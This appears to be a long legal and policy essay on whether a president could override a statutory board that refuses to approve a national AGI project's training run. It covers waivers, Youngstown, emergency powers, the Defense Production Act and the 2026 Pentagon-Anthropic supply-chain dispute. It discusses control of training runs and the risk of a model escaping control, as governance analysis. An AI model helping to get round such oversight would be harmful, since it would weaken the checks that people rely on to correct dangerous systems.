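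Taken literally, Bowman's remark goes too far because it would condemn every waiver. Suppose an army under attack has a new autonomous weapon that might save a unit this week, but the review will take two months. If the rule allows no waiver, the commander may use the weapon anyway, or someone may relabel it as semi-autonomous to avoid the review. People who break a rule once without consequences will find it easier to break it again, and the false label will stay in the files. A waiver at least records that the weapon skipped the review and who allowed it. A defense secretary who can imagine an emergency will also hesitate to sign a rule without a waiver, so the rule may never take effect. The autonomous weapons policy has had a waiver since 2012 and might not have been adopted without one.

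This case is weaker for an AGI project. A weapon that fails usually does limited damage, while a model that escapes control might do much more. And a project whose purpose is to beat a rival would have an "urgent military need" even on ordinary days.

Four conditions make a waiver narrower. If a named officer must grant it personally, he cannot easily blame anyone else for the result. Written reasons give an investigator something to check. An expiry date forces the officer to decide again once the emergency has passed, and a report brings in people who had no part in the decision. Existing waivers meet these conditions unevenly:

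| Rule | Who may waive it | Written reasons | Expiry | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 review | Deputy secretary of defense | Not required by the directive | None | To Congress, under a separate law |
| Pentagon's non-statutory AI requirements | Barrier Removal Board | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Homeland Security AI directive | Chief AI officer | Required | None | None to Congress or the public |
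| NSPM-11 rule on suppliers | Agency, by a process its head sets up | Not specified | One year at most | In writing to two White House officials within 30 days |

The NSPM-11 waiver has the tightest time limit, and the head of the agency must personally report each exception. The waiver applies to a rule that requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, one of which is that no supplier should be able to disable an AI system on which the military depends. The administration plainly wants to keep this rule, and it evidently knows how to write a narrow waiver when it wants a rule to hold.

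A report also has to arrive in time, and the bill text on 3000.09 waivers that the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces would give the secretary 30 days to send Congress the rationale and expected duration of each waiver. If a president waived an AGI board's refusal to start a training run within 14 days, the run could be more than two weeks old before Congress heard about it. A useful waiver for an AGI gate would cover one specified run and take effect only after the report had been sent. If those conditions were only in a directive, the president could delete them on the day he wanted to start the run, whereas to get around a statute he would need Congress to change it or a legal argument that it could not bind him.

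## Whether a statutory stop authority binds the commander-in-chief

Suppose Congress gave the board in the 14-day case a statutory stop authority, meaning a legal power to halt the project. The president could still claim that Congress cannot stop him from arming the country in an emergency, because the Constitution makes him commander in chief. American courts have rejected several claims of this kind, though often months or years after the president acted. The Supreme Court has never decided one about building a weapon.

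### The steel seizure of 1952

A few hours before a nationwide steel strike was due to begin on April 9, 1952, Truman ordered his secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. American troops were fighting in Korea, and Truman thought a stoppage would immediately endanger the national defense. He relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief, not on any particular statute.

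The justices explained in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (reproduced by FindLaw) that Congress had already provided other methods. One law let the government seize a plant that failed to fill its compulsory orders. The Defense Production Act let it take property for defense needs under set conditions. The Taft-Hartley Act dealt with strikes through mediation, boards of inquiry and temporary injunctions, and in 1947 Congress had rejected an amendment to add seizure. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions for a lawful seizure. Its lawyers called the procedure in the Defense Production Act "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". A president who wanted to start a training run quickly would probably make a similar objection to a safety board.

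Annenberg Classroom records that the Supreme Court ruled against Truman on June 2 by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither allowed this seizure. The other five justices in the majority each wrote separately. Fisher writes in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)* that only Black and William O. Douglas insisted that the president needed specific authority. For the other four, it mattered a great deal that Congress had considered the problem and chosen different remedies.

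The steel companies sued at once but did not win a ruling until April 30, 22 days after Truman's order, when a district judge forbade Sawyer to keep the mills. The court of appeals suspended that injunction the same day. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3, heard it on May 12 and ruled against Truman 55 days after his order. Truman then returned the mills, and the workers went on strike. On that schedule, a training run that began on the last of the president's 14 days would have run for eight days before the first ruling against him and 41 days before the Supreme Court's ruling.

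### Jackson's three categories

Later courts have often relied less on Black's opinion than on the concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, who had been Franklin Roosevelt's attorney general. Jackson thought that a president's power varies with what Congress has done, and he sorted cases into three categories:

1. If Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest. He has his own powers plus any that Congress can delegate.
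2. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, he has only his own powers. Jackson called part of this area a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on legal theory.
3. If the act goes against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb". He has only his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the matter. A court can uphold him only by finding that Congress had no power to forbid what he did.

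The 14-day case could fall into any of these categories. If Congress has been silent and the board exists only by executive order, the president can revoke the order and start the run. If Congress has authorized the project and its training runs but made the board advisory, his authority to ignore the board's advice is at its strongest. If Congress has forbidden the run unless the board approves it, his authority to proceed without that approval is at its weakest.

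A real statute might be less clear. Congress could tell the project to build AGI as fast as possible in one section and create the board in another. If Congress then funded the next run after the board had refused to approve it, the president's lawyers would argue that the appropriation overruled the board. *Youngstown* would offer limited help. *Congress, the Commander-in-Chief, and the Separation of Powers After Hamdan* argues that Jackson's scheme has proved largely ineffective where the powers of Congress and the president overlap. The criticism is fair, because the scheme does not settle how much power the president has left once Congress's powers are subtracted from his. But it does show why his lawyers would much rather argue that Congress had agreed to the run than that Congress had no power to forbid it.

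### The argument for Congress

If the statute clearly forbids an unapproved run, the argument that the president must obey has three premises:

1. The Constitution gives Congress power over the building and training of the model.
2. When Congress properly uses such a power, the president must comply, even in war.
3. Nothing about the run falls within a part of his command that Congress cannot touch.

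The first premise is the safest. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise and support armies, provide a navy, make rules for both and decide how to spend public money. Justice Jackson wrote in *Youngstown* that "only Congress can provide him an army or navy to command". Congress has also restricted weapons research. From 1993 to 2003, a statute barred work that could lead to a new low-yield nuclear weapon. Although the George W. Bush administration took a very broad view of presidential war powers, it asked Congress to repeal the ban, and Congress did.

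The classic precedent for the second premise is *Little v. Barreme* (1804), which arose from an undeclared naval war with France. Congress had authorized the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's administration told captains to also seize ships coming from those ports, and Captain George Little captured one. The Supreme Court held that Congress had excluded the second kind of seizure by specifying the first. Little had to pay damages even though he had followed orders.

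The same principle appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), which struck down Bush's military commissions at Guantánamo Bay. In footnote 23, which Opinio Juris' *Case of the Month Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006) reproduces, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the president "may not disregard limitations" that Congress has placed on his powers "in proper exercise of its own war powers". This strongly supports the principle, but the word "proper" leaves room for a president to argue that a particular limit is improper. Stevens also noted that the government had not argued otherwise, so the Court did not have to answer the best case against his view.

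The fullest historical evidence is in *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb* (Barron and Lederman, 2008), which looked for every occasion since 1789 on which a president had claimed a war power that Congress could not restrict. The study found that Congress had often regulated the conduct of war, sometimes during one, and that presidents had generally accepted this. The executive branch did not unequivocally claim a broad power to disregard such laws until 1950, and claimed one only inconsistently after that. At the time of the study, the Supreme Court had never struck down a statutory limit for invading the commander in chief's power over substantive war decisions.

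Their most telling examples come from the months when Britain seemed likely to fall. In 1940 Winston Churchill asked Roosevelt for 50 old destroyers and new torpedo boats. Jackson, then attorney general, advised that a 1917 law forbade sending the torpedo boats to a country at war, and Roosevelt canceled the sale. A year later Roosevelt wanted to send troops to Iceland, but Congress had barred the army from sending draftees and reservists outside the Western Hemisphere against their will. He sent marines and eligible soldiers, about half the number he had planned. Congress lifted the restriction only after Pearl Harbor.

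Roosevelt believed the country's safety was at stake in both cases and still obeyed the law. But the United States was not yet at war, and he needed a wary Congress to pass other measures to help Britain. He did send the destroyers, after Jackson interpreted the 1917 law as covering only ships built with the intention of sending them to a country at war. That described the torpedo boats but not the destroyers. Many lawyers found this reading unconvincing. A safety statute that defined "training run" loosely would be easy to reinterpret in the same way.

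### The argument for the president

The president's lawyers would concentrate on the third premise. They would claim that Congress cannot restrict the core of the president's command of the armed forces. In 1866 Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote in a separate opinion that Congress cannot "direct the conduct of campaigns", and the *Hamdan* majority quoted him approvingly. Even Barron and Lederman accept that Congress could not appoint someone else as commander in chief or take away all of the president's discretion to command.

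Attorney General Francis Biddle went further in 1942, while defending the military trial of eight Nazi saboteurs. He told the Supreme Court that the commander in chief, in wartime and to repel an invasion, "is not bound by a statute". Chief Justice Harlan Stone doubted that the Court should hear the argument, and Biddle agreed that it did not need to decide the point. Barron and Lederman found no other instance of Roosevelt's administration making this claim.

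On August 1, 2002, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the rest of the executive branch, used a similar theory to justify harsh interrogations. It argued in a memorandum that the federal law against torture would be unconstitutional if it interfered with interrogations that the president ordered as commander in chief. The department withdrew the memorandum after it leaked in June 2004. The replacement it issued that December left out the discussion of presidential power as unnecessary, without deciding whether the earlier argument was right.

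The memorandum is poor evidence about the Constitution, since the department disavowed it. It is more worrying as evidence of how an override might work, because for almost two years officials had a secret legal opinion that a criminal statute did not bind them. An engineer in a national AGI project who asked whether the president's order was legal might receive a similar opinion from the same office, and would have little chance of getting a second opinion.

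The president's best Supreme Court precedent is *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). Congress had passed a law letting Americans born in Jerusalem list "Israel" as their birthplace on their passports. The State Department refused to apply it, and the Court sided with the president because only he can recognize a foreign state's sovereignty over territory. In dissent, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Court had never before accepted a president's direct defiance of an act of Congress in foreign affairs. The case shows that a president can win even when his power is at its "lowest ebb" because he is acting against the will of Congress. But the majority relied on the narrow power of recognition, which building an AI model does not involve, and refused to endorse a general presidential power over foreign affairs.

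A president could also appeal to national survival. Dehn (2012) describes an alleged power to do whatever is necessary to counter an imminent threat to the nation's existence. Courts have never clearly addressed this power. Barron and Lederman allow that a president might have some basis for disregarding a statute if the nation's survival really required it, and they see more precedent for doing so when Congress is not in session. The 14-day case looks weak by that standard. A report that a rival is close behind does not show that the country will fall unless one training run starts this month, and if Congress can meet, the president can ask it for permission.

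### Building a weapon or commanding a force

Much of the dispute depends on whether training a model is more like building a weapon or commanding a force. It seems much closer to building a weapon. Engineers do it in a data center, with purchased chips and electricity, usually long before anyone uses the model in battle. In 1952, Truman's lawyers argued that because he had sent troops to Korea, he could also seize what was needed to supply them. Justice Jackson replied that no doctrine seemed to him "more sinister and alarming" than one that let a president enlarge his power at home by sending forces abroad. He would give the president the widest latitude when the military acted against the outside world, but not when it took over domestic industry.

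A rule that made commanders wait for a board's vote before using an existing model to defend the power grid against a foreign attack would come much closer to directing a campaign than a limit on training would. Training and use may also overlap. A project might keep updating a model that is defending military networks, and the president could describe each update as an operational order. He would have much less to object to if the statute covered large training runs, defined them by computing power, and left the president free to use existing models against an attack.

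The more serious constitutional problem is that a board's veto would let subordinates block the president. Although Jackson later described the president's power at its "lowest ebb" as a justice, as attorney general he doubted that Congress could give a subordinate such a veto. His destroyer opinion, *Acquisition of Naval and Air Bases in Exchange for Over-Age Destroyers* (Jackson, 1940), considered a law that barred the transfer of military equipment unless a service chief certified that the country did not need it. He wrote that stopping the commander in chief from acting without a subordinate officer's authorization was "of questionable constitutionality". He did not have to settle the point, because Roosevelt and the chief of naval operations agreed.

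Barron and Lederman explain the doubt by distinguishing limits on what the military may do from limits on who directs it. Congress has broad power to forbid an action to everyone, including the president, but less power to let a subordinate make a military judgment that the president cannot overrule. A law against any training run above a certain size would clearly be the first sort of limit, while a law that allowed the run whenever a general approved would look more like an attempt to replace the president as commander.

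The civilian board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes is an intermediate case. It would be easier to defend if Congress put it outside the Defense Department, since Barron and Lederman think Congress may give nonmilitary functions to independent agencies. The board should also decide only whether the safety case meets a standard written in the statute, not whether the country needs the model. Some independent decisions about military matters are already widely accepted. Courts-martial can overrule the president on some dismissals from the service, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) requires the executive to satisfy a special court before it conducts certain surveillance in the United States. Congress could send disputed safety cases to a similar court. But judges are more used to ruling on warrants than on safety cases, and Barron and Lederman caution that such an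 arrangement becomes more doubtful the less it resembles an ordinary legal case.

### Why Congress cannot keep the veto for itself

Congress might try to avoid the problem of subordinates by requiring one of its own committees to approve each training run. That requirement would fail the test the Supreme Court applied in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), which struck down a provision of immigration law that let either house of Congress cancel the attorney general's decision to let someone stay in the country. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights in this way only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president, who may veto it.

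Congress also cannot give the decision to an official it controls. A 1985 budget law let the comptroller general, whom Congress can remove, specify spending cuts that the president had to carry out. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court struck this down because an officer answerable to Congress was executing the law. Members of Congress could not be voting members of the AGI board, and Congress could remove the board's members only by impeachment. Whether Congress can stop the president from dismissing them is a separate question.

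Congress can still choose what happens if nobody passes a new law. If the statute allows a run unless Congress objects, the president can veto the objection, and two thirds of each house must vote to override the veto. If the statute forbids a run until the board or a new law permits it, the president must get the board's approval or enough votes in Congress to pass a law. The second default is much better for a safety veto, and *Chadha* does not prevent it.

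A president may sign a bill he wants despite objecting to a restriction in it, and raise the objection later. *A Presidential Legal Opinion* (Jackson, 1953) published Roosevelt's legal opinion on the Lend-Lease Act of 1941, which let Congress end some of his powers by a resolution he could not veto. Roosevelt privately considered this provision unconstitutional, but he signed the act because Britain urgently needed the aid. Presidents now often put such objections in public signing statements. If a president signed an AGI safety law with such a statement, the project's staff would be warned early that he might not obey the law.

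### Who could take the president to court

To bring a federal case, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The steel companies had standing because the government had publicly taken their mills. An unapproved training run might cause no injury that a court would recognize, since everyone would share the danger and it might never materialize. Individual members of Congress usually lack standing to sue when the executive ignores a law they voted for. The board could try to sue, but a judge might doubt that two parts of the executive branch under the same president can have a genuine legal dispute. Barron and Lederman expect that most wartime cases that reach the courts will involve individual rights, and that courts are much less likely to resolve disputes about military operations.

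Congress could make a court more likely to hear a challenge to an override by giving the board its own lawyers and making contractors liable for runs the board has not approved. A company that operated the data center would then face a penalty if it followed the president's order to proceed without approval, which is the kind of injury courts recognize.

Secrecy makes a lawsuit harder still. In October 2001 Bush authorized surveillance without the court orders that FISA required, and the public learned of it only in December 2005. When journalists, lawyers and others sued, a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 2007 because they could not prove that the government had listened to them. FISA had no general exception for a president who thought its process too slow, but its limits made little difference for more than four years. An AGI project could hide a training run from the public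 more easily than from its own board, whose members would know that they had not approved it. Disclosure rules would determine whether they could tell anyone.

Courts can move fast when a plaintiff has standing and the facts are public. In October 2025, after Illinois sued over a publicly visible deployment of National Guard troops in the state, a federal judge blocked it within a week of the order calling them up. The Supreme Court refused to lift the block in December. The tariff case, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), took much longer. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that an emergency powers law did not authorize tariffs that Trump had begun to impose about a year earlier. According to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts suggested that courts should be skeptical when presidents use alleged emergencies to intrude on powers reserved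 for Congress. That skepticism would help a safety board, but not if the ruling took a year.

A judge who agreed that the run was probably illegal might still refuse to stop it. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits on the navy's sonar training that a lower court had imposed to protect whales. It found that the military's need for realistic training outweighed the possible harm, without deciding whether the navy had broken environmental law. Government lawyers would make the same argument about a race with a rival, and most judges would feel unqualified to contradict the intelligence agencies. In his *Hamdan* dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas questioned the majority's "authority – or the audacity" to reject the executive's view of military necessity (U.S. Supreme Court).

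A president who broke the law would probably face no prosecution. *Trump v. United States* (2024) gave former presidents absolute immunity from criminal charges for acts within their exclusive constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. The Court described those exclusive powers as "conclusive and preclusive", a phrase Justice Jackson had used in *Youngstown* to explain why judges should examine presidential claims to such power with caution.

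Only the president has this immunity, and it does not make his order lawful. A court could still forbid the secretary in charge of the project to proceed; the steel companies, for example, sued Sawyer rather than Truman. The official who started the run could face charges if the statute made it a crime, although the president could pardon him. A pardon would not cover personal damages, but modern officials have far more protection against those than Captain Little did. The legal risk would therefore fall mostly on the people who carry out the order, and a president could remove much of it in advance.

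### Two draft clauses

The wording of the statute determines how openly a president would have to defy it. Suppose Congress is choosing between two clauses. One contains a waiver:

> No one may begin a covered training run without the Board's approval, unless the President determines that the run is necessary for national security.

The other does not:

> No one may begin a covered training run without the Board's approval. No other law authorizes such a run unless it refers to this section by name.

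Under the waiver clause, the president needs only to sign a short determination that a rival's progress makes the run necessary. His lawyers could draft it and he could sign it on the first of the 14 days. He would then be in Jackson's strongest category, because Congress has authorized him to proceed. A court would be very unlikely to second-guess his view of national security, and the staff would have no legal reason to refuse. The clause requires him to sign personally, but such a waiver can easily become routine. A 1995 law told the government to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem unless the president found that a delay was necessary for national security. For almost two decades, presidents of both parties signed that finding every six months.

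Under the strict clause, the president's options are harder. He can ask Congress for a law approving the run, and Congress could pass one within 14 days if it shares his alarm. It authorized military force three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. If he cannot persuade Congress, his lawyers may argue that the run is not "covered". They may also look for permission in an emergency statute, but the clause's second sentence makes that much harder. He might also replace the members who refused, if the law lets him.

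If none of this works, the president must either hide the run or order his staff to break the statute on the claim that the Constitution allows it. The Office of Legal Counsel would have to write an opinion defending that claim, against *Youngstown* and most of the historical record. The secretary, the project's director and the engineers would each have to decide whether to rely on it. Some might refuse, and others might ask for the order in writing or tell a member of Congress. The run might still start by day 14, but many more people would know that the president had overridden the law.

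A president would be reluctant to sign the strict clause for this reason, and supporters might need two-thirds of each house to override his veto. They could reduce his objections by exempting the use of existing models to repel an attack already under way. That exemption would cover the emergency in which his claim to command is most convincing, but training the next model in a race would still require the board's approval or a new law.

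## Emergency statutes and the Defense Production Act

A president who wanted to start the training run despite the board's refusal would rather rely on a statute than on his constitutional powers alone. If Congress had authorized the run in some other law, he would be in the strongest of Jackson's categories. Congress has passed more than a hundred laws that give the executive extra emergency powers, and the president's lawyers would search them for one that covers the run.

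### How a national emergency works

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs most of these laws. Congress passed it after a Senate committee found that four old emergencies were still in force, including one that Truman had declared during the Korean War. The act does not define an emergency and gives the president no powers of its own. Instead, it sets out how he can switch on powers in other laws:

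1. The president declares an emergency in a proclamation, which he publishes and sends to Congress.
2. He names the statutes whose powers he intends to use, either in the proclamation or in later orders.
3. The emergency ends after a year unless he gives notice, in the 90 days before the anniversary, that it will continue. He can renew it as often as he likes. Presidents have kept one emergency concerning Iran going since 1979.
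4. Congress can end the emergency by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a majority vote of both houses, without the president's signature. The Supreme Court's decision in *Chadha* invalidated that method, so in 1985 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared to build a wall on the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell 38 votes short of two thirds. An emergency declared over a rival's progress in AI could therefore last as long as the president wanted if slightly more than a third of one house supported him.

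The duty to name statutes is a more useful limit for a safety board. Declaring an emergency does not suspend the rest of the law, so the president still has to find a power that covers what he wants to do. These are some of the most relevant to an AGI project:

| Law | What the executive may do | Possible use in an AGI project |
|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Block or regulate transactions involving foreign-owned property, to deal with a foreign threat | Freeze a foreign investor's stake in an AI company |
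| Emergency military construction law | Build military facilities that Congress has not authorized, using unspent construction money | Build a data center on a military base |
| Public Law 85-804 | Change defense contracts without following ordinary contracting law | Promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Order power plants to run during an electricity emergency, with no declaration under the 1976 act | Keep the data centers supplied |

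The construction power applies "without regard to any other provision of law", but it covers putting up a building, not training a model inside it. Public Law 85-804 could weaken a safety statute indirectly. If Congress made contractors liable for any unapproved training run they joined, a government promise to pay their losses would remove much of the deterrent.

### The ruling on emergency tariffs

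Trump's tariffs tested how much power a president can draw from the broad language of an emergency law. IEEPA, which Congress passed in 1977, lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" imports. Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs on most of the world. In *Learning Resources*, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that the act did not authorize them. Chief Justice Roberts pointed out that the act's long list of powers never mentions tariffs or duties, and that when Congress means to grant tariff powers, it does so explicitly and with limits. No president before Trump had used the act to impose tariffs.

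A president who cited IEEPA to start an unapproved training run would have an even weaker textual argument. The act covers transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, and a government training run on American chips would normally involve no such property.

The ruling would help a safety board less in other respects. Roberts also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before the executive claims a power of great economic or political importance. He wrote that emergency statutes are no exception, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. The other three justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. Roberts had some support from precedent, since the Court had rejected a similar argument about emergency powers in its student-loan forgiveness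 case, as SCOTUSblog notes. The government had also conceded that a president has no inherent power to impose tariffs in peacetime. It would make no such concession about an AGI project, where the president could invoke his role as commander in chief.

Trump imposed replacement tariffs under a different law within hours of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision. When a court rules that one statute doesn't authorize an action, the president can still try another. The second sentence of the strict draft clause would guard against this.

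### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act would be much more useful to the president than IEEPA, and most of its powers do not require a declared emergency. Congress passed it in 1950, early in the Korean War, with seven titles. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four expire in 1953, including the one that allowed the president to requisition property, a power Truman had found too cumbersome to use against the steel companies. Titles I, III and VII remain.

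Title I lets the president prioritize certain contracts and allocate scarce materials, services and facilities among users. Under the priorities system, certain agencies can attach a rating to a contract, and the supplier must then fill it before unrated or lower-rated work, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains. A company that willfully disobeys commits a crime. In the 14-day case, the government could use rated orders to obtain chips or data center capacity that a company had promised to other customers. But Title I excludes employment contracts, so the president could not use it to make the company's engineers stay.

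Title III provides money through purchases, purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees. On October 8, 2026, after a war with Iran had pushed up fuel prices, the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million of this money for refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026). Two weeks later, Trump determined that petroleum production and refining were essential to national defense. Frudd (2026), in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act To Increase Petroleum Production*, reports that he cited the energy emergency he had declared in January 2025 and waived the usual statutory requirements. The law allows such a waiver if the president finds it necessary to avert a shortfall that would severely impair national defense, and his memorandum repeated that language. A president could make the same finding about AI chips, but it would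 achieve little within two weeks because new factories cannot be funded and start producing chips that quickly. An energy adviser quoted in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* made a similar point about refineries, which take months to bring units back into service.

Title VII's supporting powers let the government demand information from companies, and Biden's 2023 order used this authority to require reports on large training runs. Title VII also gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they make voluntary agreements with government approval. Rival laboratories might use such an agreement to slow down together, so the provision could serve safety as well as speed.

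Another provision of Title VII, section 707, protects anyone who complies with an order under the act from "damages or penalties", even if a court later finds the order invalid. It is uncertain how widely courts would apply this protection to an AGI project. But a company told to host an unapproved run would have good reason to ask for a Defense Production Act order first, because section 707 would reassure its lawyers more than a Justice Department opinion would. A safety statute that relied on contractor liability would need to exclude this protection explicitly.

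Congress has broadened the act beyond war to cover natural hazards, terrorist attacks and other emergencies. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticizes administrations of both parties for using it as a general tool to subsidize favored industries. The criticism applies better to Title III than to Title I, but it suggests that a president could easily describe an AGI project as national defense, since the project would fit that description far better than many things the act has funded.

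### Whether the act is still in force

Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. Those parts lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress then extended them to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a House bill that would extend them by five years and change several provisions.

The act did not lapse again at the end of September. A stopgap spending law, signed on September 2 according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, funds the government through December 11. The bill text from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) includes a section extending the Defense Production Act, probably also to December 11, since neighboring sections extend other laws to that date. Trump's use of Title III on October 22, also reported in The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold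 War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*, is consistent with the act still being in force. By early December, Congress had apparently not passed a longer extension.

The short renewals give Congress regular chances to limit how a president could use the act for AI, but they would be a poor defense against a sudden override. Congress has usually renewed the act, and the act only has to be in force on the day the president signs the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that some provisions never expire, and Section 707 is one of them.

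### The Pentagon's demand to Anthropic

In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic, which had set limits on what the military could do with its model, Claude. Anthropic had won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, and Claude was the first model from a leading AI company to run on classified government networks. In a later court petition, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says that the Pentagon first used Claude under a usage policy written for the government. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum made "any lawful use" the standard for all the Pentagon's AI contracts.

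On Tuesday, February 24, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth warned that he would otherwise use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide its technology. In an article excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote that Hegseth probably meant Title I, and called this an "enormous escalation" from Biden's use of Title VII to collect information. Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act does not cover AI, but it did not make every demand under the act lawful.

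Rozenshtein distinguished two demands the Pentagon might make. It might demand the existing Claude without the limits in Anthropic's contract, or it might order Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove restrictions the company had built into the model.

He considered the first and more likely demand legally contested. The dispute depends largely on whether an unrestricted Claude is the same product as the restricted one. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject a rated order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could reply that the model is identical with or without the policy, and that a supplier should not be able to avoid a compulsory order by writing its objections into its terms.

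An order to retrain the model would be much harder to defend, because it would make the company create something it had never sold. It would also be harder to enforce than an order to deliver the model without a contractual limit, because retraining takes skilled work by people whom Title I cannot compel. An engineer who thought the new version dangerous could resign or work slowly, and the government would struggle to prove that the slow work was deliberate.

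### From a threat to a blacklist

The two sides did not reach an agreement. On February 27, Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Hegseth had earlier proposed compelling Anthropic to supply Claude, but nothing public suggests that the government ever issued the threatened Title I order.

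On March 3 Hegseth formally found that Claude's continued use in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", that the matter was urgent, and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Hegseth also designated the company under a second law, and because challenges under the two laws go to different courts, Anthropic had to sue twice.

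Anthropic won the case in California. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin set aside the designation under the second law, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She held that a supplier's good-faith enforcement of its usage restrictions is not such a risk. She also found that the department had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. In her view, the government wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing it, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

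Anthropic lost the other case on September 25, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the March 3 designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, and Judge Gregory Katsas held that a supplier can do this without bad intentions. By its own account, Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought the definition depended on its actions, not its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law let the government blacklist a contractor for openly enforcing restrictions. The ruling covers Pentagon work and does not bar Anthropic from the federal government as a whole.

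On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing. It argued that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. It also said the Pentagon had skipped the notice and response steps the law requires. The panel had treated those failures as harmless because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. That reasoning is worrying if procedure is meant to slow an override, because it excuses an official from hearing objections once he has made up his mind.

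The government opposed the rehearing on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the full court had not announced whether it would take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will take it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. By November 20, the designation had been in effect for more than eight months, and Anthropic said it had lost billions of dollars in business.

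### The Pentagon's case

The strongest argument for the Pentagon is democratic. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law on surveillance or weapons, but neither chose Anthropic's chief executive. If a vendor can decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, it holds some public power without answering to the public. Even people who like Anthropic's two limits might object if another company refused to let its model help defend an ally because it hoped to do business with the attacker.

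A commander also needs to know before an operation that his tools will work. The appeals court thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block tasks the department considered necessary. A restriction the company announces in advance is less dangerous than a hidden one, but the military may still not want to depend on a supplier that can add another.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else. They are weaker reasons for barring every defense contractor from using Claude in Pentagon work, and they do not justify punishing a company for its opinions, which Judge Lin found had happened. The democratic argument also assumes that elected officials have set the limits. Rozenshtein argued that Congress should write the rules for military AI, and that the quarrel arose because it had not. "Any lawful use" is a modest demand where the law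 is detailed, but many of the limits on autonomous weapons are in a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite.

If elected government should decide, as the Pentagon argues, that is also a reason to obey a safety board that Congress has created. Both houses would have passed the statute, and either a president would have signed it or Congress would have overridden his veto. A later president who ignored the board would be replacing elected government's decision with his own.

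### A vendor's refusal and a board's refusal

Anthropic kept its two limits on Claude, but the military got what it wanted from other suppliers that accepted the Pentagon's terms. A contractor's veto usually constrains the government only to the extent that the government needs that contractor. If a national AGI project depended on a single company, the president could not replace that company as easily and would have more reason to use Title I.

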